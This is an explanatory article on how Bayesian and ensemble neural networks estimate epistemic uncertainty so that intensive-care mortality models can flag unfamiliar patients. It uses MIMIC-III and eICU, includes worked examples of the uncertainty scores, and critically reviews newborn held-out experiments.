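# Using predictive uncertainty to flag out-of-domain patients in intensive care mortality models

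## Mortality models in intensive care and the patients they were not trained on

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients in immediate danger of death, and its staff record their heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood chemistry around the clock. A mortality model is a formula that uses these records to estimate the chance that a patient will die. Doctors have had such formulas for decades, and today they are often neural networks trained on the records of tens of thousands of earlier patients. A model produces an estimate even for a patient quite unlike those it was trained on. That estimate may be worthless, and a doctor can't tell this from the number alone. *Bayesian Modelling in Practice* (Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues, 2019) proposes estimating the model's uncertainty about each patient and warning the doctor when it is high.

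Older formulas handled unfamiliar patients more bluntly, by excluding listed groups. APACHE IV, which hospitals use mainly to compare the performance of ICUs, applies logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) to data from a patient's first 24 hours. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) explains that APACHE IV gives no prediction for burns patients, certain transplant patients, people readmitted during the same hospital stay and anyone who stays less than four hours. In that database, 64,623 of 200,859 ICU stays lack a prediction, for such reasons or because nobody documented a diagnosis on the first day. A written list is easy to understand and check, but it covers only the kinds of patient its designers thought of, so it leaves out patients with a new disease.

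### From bedside records to a risk

Much of the research on this question uses a task that *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) set up as a common benchmark. The model receives data from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay and estimates the probability that the patient will die before leaving the hospital. Its 17 input variables are heart rate, three blood pressure readings, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, blood glucose, blood pH, capillary refill (how fast colour returns to pressed skin), height, weight, and four entries from the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside rating of consciousness.

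Nurses and machines take these measurements at irregular times, but a simple network needs the same number of inputs for every patient. Researchers therefore divide each variable's record into seven overlapping windows (the whole period, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%) and compute the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements in each. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, used 17 variables, which gives 714 inputs per patient (17 × 7 × 6). Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, wanted to compare two databases and kept the 14 variables that both contain, which leaves 588. They put all columns on a common scale and filled gaps with the column's average. Filling gaps this way can make unusual patients harder to find, because a patient with few measurements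 gets many average values and so looks more typical than they are, except in the columns that count measurements.

The model outputs one number between 0 and 1, the predicted risk of death. If the model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a risk of 0.1 die. The usual outcome is death in hospital, but *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) also covers death within two or three days of admission to the ICU and within 30 days or a year of discharge.

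### MIMIC-III and eICU

Nearly all of this work depends on two public databases. MIMIC-III holds the records of ICU patients at one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, from 2001 to 2012. Researchers can use it for free after they take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement. Ruhe and colleagues count 46,520 patients, including 7,821 newborns, and 58,976 admissions. Other papers give slightly different totals, partly because one patient can have several hospital admissions and one admission can include several ICU stays (Meijerink and colleagues start from 61,532 stays). *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that adults had a median age of 65.8 years and a median ICU stay of 2.1 days, and that 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death.

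eICU is wider and shallower in time. It covers 139,367 patients in 335 units at 208 US hospitals, all admitted in 2014 or 2015, and the data come from a telehealth service through which the company Philips lets remote staff monitor ICU patients. Most of the hospitals are not teaching hospitals. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III does not take part in the service, as Pollard and colleagues point out, so the two databases are independent of each other and each can play the part of "another hospital" for a model fitted to the other. eICU is still in use: *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* drew on it in 2026 and describes it as data from adult ICUs.

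Mortality models are trained on only part of a database. Harutyunyan and colleagues began with more than 60,000 stays in MIMIC-III. They removed hospital admissions with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units, because it would be unclear which stay the outcome belonged to. They also removed patients under 18, because children's physiology differs from adults'. That left 42,276 stays. They then removed stays that lasted under 48 hours or had no recorded length, and stays with no measurements in the first 48 hours, which halved the cohort to 21,139 stays. Of these, 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. Ulmer and colleagues applied similar filters to eICU and kept 38,072 stays, with a mortality of 12.53%.

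These rules define the training population. A model fitted to the 21,139 stays has no training data on children, on people who returned to an ordinary ward after a day, or on people so ill that they died on the first night. Other teams used different rules. Ruhe and colleagues kept newborns out of the training data, chose 25 clinical features and trained on 36,944 patients. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) follows their method with 44 features and 40,406 training stays, and holds out 5,357 newborn admissions. Death rates were 1.1% for the newborn admissions and 8.4% for the training stays. Two models trained on MIMIC-III can therefore have quite different training populations, and a patient who is out-of-domain for one may be in-domain for the other.

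### What makes a patient out-of-domain

Each patient's input numbers form a row, *x*. The training patients' rows come from a distribution *p*(*x*), which describes how common each combination of values is among them. New patients' rows come from a distribution *q*(*x*). Ulmer and colleagues call a patient out-of-distribution, or out-of-domain, when *q*(*x*) differs from *p*(*x*). This difference is usually called covariate shift, because statisticians call inputs covariates.

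Some authors define covariate shift more strictly, requiring that the relationship between inputs and outcome, *p*(*y*|*x*), stay the same while only the distribution of inputs changes. Ulmer and colleagues drop this requirement, which is hard to meet in medicine. For example, a resting heart rate of 140 beats a minute is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult, so the same input carries a different risk in the two groups.

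Their definition applies to populations and reveals little about any single patient. Suppose a hospital starts to admit patients from a second town who are somewhat older on average. All of them are out-of-domain by this definition, yet many will have combinations of values that were common in the training data, and no method that examines only those values could identify them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses a narrower definition, under which the inputs must differ significantly from the training data and represent situations absent from training. Inputs that meet this definition are much easier to detect. To show how different their test groups were, Ulmer and colleagues compared each group with the remaining training patients one feature at a time and reported the share of features with a statistically significant difference.

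Patients can fall outside a model's training domain for several reasons. Ulmer and colleagues give the large-scale example of COVID-19, since models built before the outbreak may have had no training patients with its combination of symptoms. A smaller change can occur when a hospital adopts a new policy of sending patients to intensive care after an operation that used to lead to another ward. A second hospital may also start using the model with different protocols and a different mix of illnesses. In other cases, the original training data included few or no members of some ethnic group, or only one sex.

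Other patients are ordinary, but their recorded data are wrong. Meijerink and colleagues list faulty sensors, software bugs and typing errors as causes. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) records several such faults that the database's maintainers had to repair: observations with mistyped times, laboratory results that mixed percentages with counts, and a verbal score on the Glasgow coma scale that was off by one point for patients on one of the hospital's two record systems. The verbal score is one of the 17 inputs to the standard mortality task. A one-point error would hardly make a patient look unusual, which suggests that the data faults most worth catching are not always the easiest to see.

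A mortality model may predict well for a group of patients that its training data left out, because signs such as low blood pressure and a worsening coma score are dangerous in most diseases, including new ones. But nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

### Uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the model

A predicted mortality risk of 50% expresses uncertainty, but Meijerink and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the patient's outcome is itself uncertain or the model lacked data on similar patients.

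Two men of 70 with pneumonia may have identical measurements for their first 48 hours, yet one recovers and the other has a stroke on the ninth day and dies. If half of all such patients die, the right prediction for both men is a 50% risk of death. The uncertainty about whether each man will die is called aleatoric, meaning that data from more patients with the same measurements would not remove it. A new kind of measurement, such as a scan of the arteries, might reduce it by distinguishing the two men.

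Now suppose a woman has a disease that is absent from the training data. Five networks fitted to the same records agree closely about the men with pneumonia but give her risks of 10%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 75%. All five fit the known patients equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Records of a few hundred patients with her disease would reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty includes uncertainty about both a model's parameter values and the choice of model, but common methods mostly address the parameters.

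The proposal to warn clinicians relies on the second kind, epistemic uncertainty, which should be low for patients who resemble many training patients and should rise as the resemblance fades. If a model can report it as a number for each patient, the hospital can choose a threshold above which the doctor sees a warning that this combination of symptoms and vital signs has rarely or never occurred in the training data. Ruhe and colleagues proposed this and reported that it worked for newborns. Meijerink and colleagues and Ulmer and colleagues, who worked at the same Amsterdam company, Pacmed, soon found that most such scores did poorly on more realistic groups. One weakness is that, in the example of the woman, the warning depends on the five networks disagreeing about her, and networks fitted to the same records could just as well agree on a wrong answer.

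### Two scores that share a name

Papers in this field use the name AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for two different figures. Each is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of another. An example with five invented patients is enough to show both.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Uncertainty score | Population |
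|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | died | 0.06 | familiar |
| B | 0.55 | survived | 0.12 | familiar |
| C | 0.40 | died | 0.09 | familiar |
| D | 0.20 | survived | 0.10 | out-of-domain |
| E | 0.05 | survived | 0.02 | out-of-domain |

The mortality AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. There are six such pairs here. A outranks all three survivors, and C outranks D and E but falls below B, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. All but one of the neural models that Ulmer and colleagues compared scored about the same, between 0.83 and 0.85 on both databases. AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every risk in this example would make the calibration much worse but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

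The detection AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one out-of-domain patient and one familiar patient, in which the out-of-domain patient has the higher uncertainty score. It doesn't use the predicted risks or the deaths. D scores higher than A and C but not B, and E scores higher than none of them, so the AUROC is 2/6, or 0.33. Guessing would give 0.5, so the uncertainty score does worse than chance on these five patients, and a warning based on it would tend to flag familiar patients instead of out-of-domain ones.

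To measure detection AUROC on real data, Meijerink and colleagues remove a group from the training set, fit the model to everyone else, mix the removed group with ordinary test patients and rank them all by uncertainty. Scoring this ranking requires knowing which population each patient came from, but not who died, so a good mortality AUROC is no evidence of a good detection AUROC. Failing to flag a group may do little harm if the model predicts well for it. Groups for which both figures are low are more worrying, because their predicted risks are unreliable and no warning appears.

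## How a model's uncertainty about one patient is computed

An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, so it predicts the same risk for the same patient every time, leaving no spread to measure. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore collect several plausible sets of weights, compute the patient's risk with each, and summarize the results as one number.

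A network with weights *w* turns a patient's data *x* into a risk *p* = *f*(*x*, *w*). Using *K* sets of weights produces *K* risks for the same patient. The doctor sees their mean, *p̄*, and the uncertainty score is computed from the same *K* risks. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the sets of weights.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn against treating a predicted risk close to 0 or 1 as a confident prediction. The network first computes a number that can take any value, then converts it to a risk between 0 and 1. If that number keeps rising as blood pressure falls, a patient whose pressure is far below any in the training data gets a risk close to 1, even though no training patient supports that prediction. Several networks that fit the training data equally well might give this patient different risks, with an average further from 1.

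### Bayes by Backprop

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution *P*(*w*) over the weights that ignores the data. The training data *D* then turn the prior into a posterior:

*P*(*w*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*w*) *P*(*w*) / *P*(*D*)

Weights that fit the recorded deaths and survivals well become more probable. When many different settings of the weights fit equally well, the posterior stays broad, and networks drawn from it can predict different risks for the same patient. Calculating the posterior requires *P*(*D*), a sum over every possible setting of the weights. Even a small mortality network has about 20,000 weights, so nobody can compute this sum.

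Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, the variational posterior *q*(*w*|*θ*). It gives each weight its own normal distribution with a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and it treats the weights as independent of one another. Training adjusts *θ*, the list of all these means and spreads, until *q* lies as close as possible to the true posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior directly, but a rearrangement gets round this:

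log *P*(*D*) = ELBO(*θ*) + KL(*q*(*w*|*θ*) ‖ *P*(*w*|*D*))

ELBO(*θ*) = E*q*[log *P*(*D*|*w*)] − KL(*q*(*w*|*θ*) ‖ *P*(*w*))

Here E*q* means the average over weights drawn from *q*. The left side of the first line does not depend on *θ*, so any increase in the ELBO during training reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Statisticians call *P*(*D*) the evidence. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO can't exceed log *P*(*D*), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

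A computer can estimate every term in the second line. The first term rewards weights that predict the training outcomes well, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Only the first term is summed over patients, so with more patients the data have more influence and the spreads tend to narrow. If a weight has no effect on the prediction for any training patient, only the penalty matters, and the weight's distribution stays close to the prior. Such a weight may still affect the prediction for an unfamiliar patient, in which case the sampled risks should differ.

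One training step goes as follows:

1. For every weight, draw a random number *ε* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Set the weight to *μ* + *σε*. A weight with *μ* = 0.50 and *σ* = 0.10 becomes 0.38 if *ε* is −1.2.
3. With these weights, compute log *q*(*w*|*θ*) − log *P*(*w*) − log *P*(*D*|*w*), a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO.
4. Use backpropagation, the standard way of finding how each parameter affects a network's error, to adjust *μ* and *σ* so that this number falls.

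The computer stores a number *ρ* and calculates *σ* = log(1 + e^*ρ*), which keeps *σ* positive. The prior is a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, a narrow one that holds most weights near zero and a wide one that lets a few grow large. Blundell and colleagues also tried adjusting the prior during training, but it quickly adapted to the network's poor initial weights, and the results got worse.

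To predict a patient's mortality, Ruhe and colleagues drew *T* sets of weights from the trained distribution and computed the patient's risk of death with each set. They used the mean of the *T* risks as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty score.

The method doubles the number of parameters and can be hard to train. In the comparison by Ulmer and colleagues, it had a mortality AUROC of 0.63 on MIMIC-III, against 0.85 for an ordinary network, even after 60 trials of different settings. They suspected that a mixture of two normal distributions was too simple a prior for their 588 features. In their final settings, the two distributions had standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.61, so they were similar in width rather than one wide and one narrow. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* reports an AUROC of 0.895 for the same method with 44 features, which suggests that the poor result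 had more to do with Ulmer and colleagues' set-up than with the method itself.

### The low-rank version

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* reduces the number of parameters by changing how the network stores its weights. A layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs has an *m* × *n* matrix of weights, *W*. The low-rank network writes this matrix as a product of two thin ones:

*W* = *AB*ᵀ

*A* has *m* rows and *B* has *n* rows, and both have only *r* columns. Bayes by Backprop then learns a mean and a spread for each of the *r*(*m* + *n*) entries of *A* and *B*, instead of each of the *mn* entries of *W*. The network for MIMIC-III had two hidden layers of 128 units and *r* = 15, so the matrix between them needs 3,840 entries instead of 16,384. The whole network has 13,600 parameters, compared with 22,400 for a single ordinary network of this shape, 44,800 for the full Bayesian network and 112,000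 for an ensemble of five.

The product form also makes the weights correlated, whereas in the original method they vary independently. Each entry of *W* is a sum of *r* products, and entries in the same row use the same numbers from *A*, so they tend to vary together from one sample to the next. But the product form restricts *W*, because all its rows must be combinations of the same 15 patterns. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how quickly the matrix's singular values, which measure the importance of successive patterns, fall towards zero.

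The low-rank network reduces memory use more than training time. Training the small mortality network was barely faster. On a larger text classifier, the low-rank version cut the parameters from 19.8 million to 1.5 million and halved peak memory, but in a controlled comparison one pass through the data took 5.9 seconds instead of 6.5. A mortality model of the usual size already fits on any laptop, so the smaller parameter count matters little in intensive care. On MIMIC-III, the low-rank network had the same mortality AUROC as the full Bayesian network but fell below the ensemble's 0.929, and its predicted probabilities fitted the outcomes less well than those of either. Its higher detection score on newborns is a better reason to consider it.

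### MC dropout

Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout is usually turned off for prediction, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They pass the same patient through the network *T* times, with a new random selection of units switched off each time, and record the mean and variance of the predictions. This method is called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, after the general name for calculation by random sampling.

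The method does not change the trained network, so a hospital could apply it to an existing model as long as that model was trained with dropout. The passes can also run in parallel. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass uses a different set of weights. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that defines a probability distribution over functions. They also tested the method on measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the last training date, a network with ordinary dropout predicted a senseless value with full confidence. MC dropout also predicted a senseless value, but with wide uncertainty.

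Ruhe and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring Bayes by Backprop to MC dropout. First, good uncertainty estimates require carefully tuned dropout rates, and tuning is impractical if every layer has its own rate. Second, they cited the criticism that the spread of MC dropout's predictions does not shrink as data accumulate. If the dropout rate is one third, a third of the units drop out on every pass, whether the network learned from 500 patients or 500,000. This is a serious objection in principle to using MC dropout to measure epistemic uncertainty. However, MC dropout did not worsen mortality predictions in Ulmer and colleagues' experiments, where its AUROC of 0.849 on MIMIC-III was as good as any other model's.

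*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated another weakness of MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop on a small artificial problem. Both methods were too certain in the gaps between groups of training points, because neither accounts properly for how weights depend on one another. A model trained only on young accident victims and elderly heart patients would have such a gap in middle age.

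### Ensembles

The most direct way to get several sets of weights is to train several networks, which together form an ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Each network starts from different random weights and trains with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Because many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, networks that start with different weights tend to end with different weights. A bootstrapped ensemble also varies the training data, giving each network a different but overlapping subset of the patients. A rare kind of patient may then be missing from some networks' training data, so the networks can disagree more about similar patients later.

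An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and five times as much storage as one network. Its size is also fixed in advance, whereas a user of Bayes by Backprop or MC dropout can draw as many predictions as needed, such as 10 or 200.

Random starts do not guarantee variety. Training often includes a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero to prevent overfitting, and Pearce and colleagues found that this pulls the members of an ensemble towards the same solution. Dropping the penalty keeps them apart but lets them overfit. Their anchored ensemble gives each member its own random point, the anchor, and pulls the member towards that. Member *j* minimises

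(average cross-entropy over *N* patients) + (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*θ*ⱼᵢ − *a*ⱼᵢ)² / (2*σ*ᵢ²)

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for predicted probabilities. The sum runs over the weights, where *θ*ⱼᵢ is the member's *i*-th weight, *a*ⱼᵢ is the matching coordinate of its anchor, and *σ*ᵢ² is the prior variance. The anchor is drawn from the prior and stays fixed during training. Pearce and colleagues got better results when they drew the anchor and the member's starting weights separately than when they used the starting weights as the anchor.

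The pull weakens as *N* grows, so on familiar patients the data dominate and the members agree. A weight that the training data do not affect ends up exactly at its anchor. Each member has a different anchor, so the members differ in these weights as much as draws from the prior would.

The remaining error is easy to calculate for a single weight. If the prior variance is 1 and the data alone would determine the weight with a variance of 1, the exact Bayesian posterior variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The anchored ensemble's variance is 0.5² = 0.25, half the exact value. If the data contain no information about the weight, both variances are 1 and the ensemble is exact. Pearce and colleagues prove this pattern by assuming that all the distributions are normal, which is only roughly true for real networks. The pattern is encouraging for spotting unfamiliar patients, because the ensemble's uncertainty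 is right for the weights that the training data did not determine.

Their tests on images suggest that anchoring helps less when unfamiliar data resemble the training data. They trained networks to recognise types of clothing and counted how often the networks assigned a probability of at least 90% to one class. On random noise, a single network did so 36% of the time, five networks pulled towards zero did so 14% of the time, and five anchored networks 0.6%. On the unfamiliar images closest to the training data, the figures were 58%, 43% and 45%, so anchoring was no better than pulling the networks towards zero. A patient from another hospital is probably more like those images than like random noise.

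Anchoring also slightly reduced accuracy in intensive care. Ulmer and colleagues measured a mortality AUROC of 0.837 on MIMIC-III for the anchored ensemble, compared with 0.847 for a plain one. They think the anchors may keep ensemble members from settling on the same good solution, so the property that creates useful disagreement could also worsen the predictions.

### Equally good networks, different risks

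In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) measured how much mortality predictions in MIMIC-III vary with a network's random seed. They used recurrent networks, which process a patient's record in sequence, here in one-day blocks. The records included medications, laboratory results and clinical notes. The team searched for the best settings once, then trained 200 copies that differed only in the seed.

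The copies performed almost identically on the usual measures. Their mortality AUROC on test patients averaged 0.862, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between copies, and all were well calibrated. Yet the predicted risks for some patients varied by up to 57.5 percentage points. That is an extreme case, and a range over 200 networks will be wider than a range over five. Still, a hospital that installed one of these networks could not have known which patients' predicted risks depended on the seed.

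The networks' disagreement also affected the decision to raise an alarm. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own alarm threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths. The networks agreed on the decision for one patient but were badly split on another.

They then asked whether one Bayesian network could replace the 200, and which of its parts needed random weights. On MIMIC-III, randomising only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, drug or test result inside the network, was enough. This version had 7.2 million parameters and predicted about as well as the ensemble, whose 200 networks of 6.16 million parameters each total 1.2 billion. Its spread of risks also resembled the ensemble's, though they compared the two by eye and for four patients. On eICU, a network with random weights throughout did better on most measures than one with only random embeddings.

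Epistemic uncertainty should be greater for words the model has seen less often, and in these embeddings it was. Common words in the notes, such as "the" and "with", had narrow distributions, while words with only a few hundred occurrences, such as "labwork" and "anesthesiologist", had wide ones. For whole patients, disagreement between the networks rose steadily with age, as did the death rate, and it was greater on average for patients who died than for those who survived. A high score could therefore mean that a patient was very ill, rather than that the model had seen few similar patients. Dusenberry and colleagues showed that equally good networks disagree about individual patients, but they did not test the networks on groups missing from the training data, so we don't know from their results whether the networks disagree most about unfamiliar patients.

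### Four scores

Once a patient has *K* risks, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, there are several ways to reduce them to one number. Ulmer and colleagues compared four.

The simplest is the **maximum class probability**, which needs only one network:

*c* = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.1 both give *c* = 0.9. Low values of *c* mean uncertainty, so a warning system would use 1 − *c*.

The **standard deviation** of the predicted risk measures how far the predictions lie from their mean:

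*s* = √[(1/*K*) Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *p̄*)²]

The variance that Ruhe and colleagues used is *s*², which puts patients in the same order and so has the same detection AUROC.

**Predictive entropy** depends only on the mean risk:

*H*(*p̄*) = −*p̄* ln *p̄* − (1 − *p̄*) ln(1 − *p̄*)

Entropy, measured in nats when natural logarithms are used, is highest at ln 2 = 0.693, when the mean risk is 50%, and falls to zero as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. The appendix of Ulmer and colleagues describes this relationship backwards in words but gives the standard formula. When there are only two outcomes, entropy and maximum class probability both depend only on how far the risk is from 50%. They therefore rank patients identically for a single network, so reporting both is redundant.

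**Mutual information** subtracts the average entropy of the single predictions:

*I* = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*K*) Σₖ *H*(*p*ₖ)

If every network gives the same risk, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. If the networks are individually confident but contradict one another, the first term is large and the second small, so the mutual information is large. Ulmer and colleagues describe it as the only one of these scores that reflects epistemic uncertainty alone. But the standard deviation is also zero only when all the networks agree, so the two scores are closely related. They differ in how they weigh disagreement at different levels of risk. Two networks that give 0.49 and 0.51 have the same standard deviation, 0.01, as two that give 0.01 and 0.03. The mutual information is about 0.0002 for the first pair and 0.0027 for the second, some 13 times as much, because moving from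 1% to 3% triples the risk.

None of these formulas shows why the predictions vary. *Modeling the Uncertainty in Electronic Health Records* (Qiu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) also trains a network on MIMIC-III and makes 100 random draws per patient, but it keeps the weights fixed, even though it calls its network Bayesian. The network estimates how noisy each patient's data are, and the draws add noise of that size just before the final risk is computed. The estimated noise rose, as it should, when more of the test patients' measurements were deleted. This noise represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the paper lists the lack of epistemic uncertainty as a limitation. Readers therefore have to check whether a model's weights vary, even when a paper's title mentions "Bayesian" and "uncertainty".

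### Three patients

Suppose five networks each predict the risk of death for three invented patients.

| Patient | Five predicted risks | Maximum class probability | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.283 | 0.693 | 0.180 |
| C | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |

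The maximum class probability here uses the mean of the five risks, which is 0.5 for patient B. The predictions differ from that mean by 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The squares of these differences average 0.08, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.08, or 0.283. The entropies of the five predictions are 0.325, 0.611, 0.693, 0.611 and 0.325, which average 0.513. Subtracting this average from 0.693, the entropy of the mean risk, gives a mutual information of 0.180.

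Patients A and B have the same mean risk and the same predictive entropy, so a warning based on entropy would treat them alike, even though A resembles the two men with pneumonia and B resembles the woman with the unfamiliar disease. Standard deviation and mutual information distinguish A from B.

Patient C gets the lowest possible score on both measures of disagreement and a low entropy, so no warning would appear. C may be recovering from a routine operation, like thousands of patients in the training data. But C may instead have a disease that was absent from the training data, with measurements that all five networks happen to extrapolate to the same low risk. The five predictions would be the same in both cases, and so would any score calculated from them. Even if the networks disagreed a little, the variance could not rise much with a mean risk of 1%. Telling the two cases apart requires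 information beyond the predicted risks, such as how far C's measurements lie from those of the training patients. Some newer networks take this distance into account when they make the prediction.

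## The newborn tests on MIMIC-III

To test whether an uncertainty score flags unfamiliar patients, researchers need a group that the model has never seen and that they can identify with certainty. Newborns can serve as that group in MIMIC-III, whose records from a Boston hospital cover both newborns and adults. Ruhe and colleagues held the newborns out of training in 2019, and two studies from 2026 repeated the test with more methods. All three studies found higher average uncertainty for newborns than for adults, but the scores separate the two groups less well than those averages suggest.

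### The 2019 experiment

Ruhe and colleagues trained their network, which had two hidden layers of 128 units, with Bayes by Backprop. It estimated the risk of death during the admission from 25 features, including blood pressure, potassium and age. When a patient had an arterial blood pressure reading, the team used it instead of the cuff reading. They removed values more than eight interquartile ranges out (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data). They set aside 9,237 ICU stays for testing.

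Before running the network on the newborns, Ruhe and colleagues replaced features that obviously differed, such as age and weight, with the averages of the training patients, because an age of zero would have identified every newborn. Each input therefore combined an average adult's age and weight with a newborn's heart rate, blood pressure and blood chemistry.

The uncertainty score, the variance of the sampled risks, was on average about 230% higher for newborns. The researchers then held out Black patients, a group much closer to the training population, citing research on ethnic differences in response to heart failure treatment. Mean uncertainty for this group was 130% higher (p < 0.0001).

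The second result is hard to interpret. The p-value shows that such a rise would be unlikely if the two groups had the same average uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much their scores overlap. Ruhe and colleagues don't report a detection AUROC for Black patients or whether the model predicted deaths less well in this group. The size of the rise is also surprising, because adults' vital signs and blood values fall in largely the same ranges across ethnic groups. The held-out patients may have been sicker, which could explain the rise, since the predictions of Dusenberry and colleagues' networks also varied more for patients who died. Comparing patients with similar predicted risks could have tested this.

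A more useful figure for newborns is the detection AUROC of 0.759, which means that the newborn had a higher uncertainty score than the adult in about three of every four newborn-adult pairs. In their poster, Ruhe and colleagues present this as evidence that the Bayesian network is much more effective than an ordinary one, whose output probabilities gave 0.498, no better than guessing. The comparison favours the Bayesian network, but that network still gave the adult the higher uncertainty score in about one pair in four.

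### Errors on familiar patients

Ruhe and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty could predict mistakes on ordinary test patients. When they sorted these patients by uncertainty, the total cross-entropy loss of the most uncertain fifth was about 20 times that of the most certain fifth, for whom the mortality AUROC was close to 1.

A large gap is to be expected when most patients survive. The network gives many of them a risk near zero, and at that level the sampled risks can't vary much. The paper uses this fact to prove a bound on the loss. A surviving patient with a predicted risk of 1% adds a loss of 0.01, while a patient with a predicted risk of 50% adds 0.69 whether or not they survive. Sorting patients by how close their predicted risk is to 50% could therefore produce a large gap without any Bayesian network.

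The appendix has a fairer comparison, which tests how well the Bayesian network's standard deviation and an ordinary network's output probability separate wrong predictions from right ones. The Bayesian network had the higher AUROC, at 0.837 against 0.797, but the ordinary network had the higher area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.377 against 0.326. The second measure summarises the share of flagged predictions that are wrong as the threshold changes. The comparison is loose because each network ranked its own errors, but it gives little reason to prefer Bayesian uncertainty for this purpose.

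Ruhe and colleagues also trained a gradient boosting model on the same data. This type of model adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. When they sorted its predictions by the Bayesian network's uncertainty, the loss was again concentrated among the patients with high uncertainty. The boosting model had a lower total loss than the network, so they suggested that a hospital could keep its better-performing model for predictions and run a Bayesian network alongside it only for warnings.

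They don't explain this result or investigate when it holds. The simplest explanation is that the same patients are hard to predict for both models. If a patient's measurements are consistent with either survival or death, any model trained on those measurements will predict a middling risk and have a substantial loss. In that case the uncertainty score identifies hard cases, which need not be unfamiliar ones. The experiment used ordinary test patients, so it doesn't show that the network's uncertainty would reveal a boosting model's errors on newborns.

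### The same test in 2026

Two studies by the same two statisticians at McGill University used the newborns again. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* compares ways of obtaining the sampled risks. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) keeps the low-rank network and mainly compares scores computed from its samples. Both studies train on the same adult stays with the same 44 features, and test on 4,490 other adult stays and the 5,357 newborn admissions. Because deaths are rare, both weight each death in the training data about 11.9 times as heavily as each survival.

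Toure and Stephens set every newborn's age to the adult training average, as Ruhe and colleagues had done. If weight was among the inputs, they would have done the same for it. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* follows the 2019 preprocessing, but its appendix does not mention the newborns' age. The two studies report the same average detection AUROC for the low-rank network, so they probably handled age in the same way.

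Other inputs may still distinguish the newborns from adults. The 44 features include the length of the ICU stay and the time spent in hospital beforehand. A premature baby may stay for weeks, and a baby born in the hospital can hardly have spent days there before intensive care. Some of the detection may therefore come from administrative data instead of physiology. Length of stay is also a strange input for a mortality model, since nobody knows it until the stay ends. Filling in missing values has the opposite effect, because a baby who never had a particular blood test is assigned the adult median and looks more typical.

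*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the following results, with mutual information as the uncertainty score. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Detection AUROC (newborns) | Mortality AUROC (adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank Bayesian network | 0.802 ± 0.018 | 0.895 ± 0.001 |
| Full Bayes by Backprop | 0.770 ± 0.051 | 0.895 ± 0.004 |
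| Ensemble of five networks | 0.738 ± 0.061 | 0.929 ± 0.002 |
| Low-rank network started from trained weights | 0.713 ± 0.069 | 0.898 ± 0.001 |
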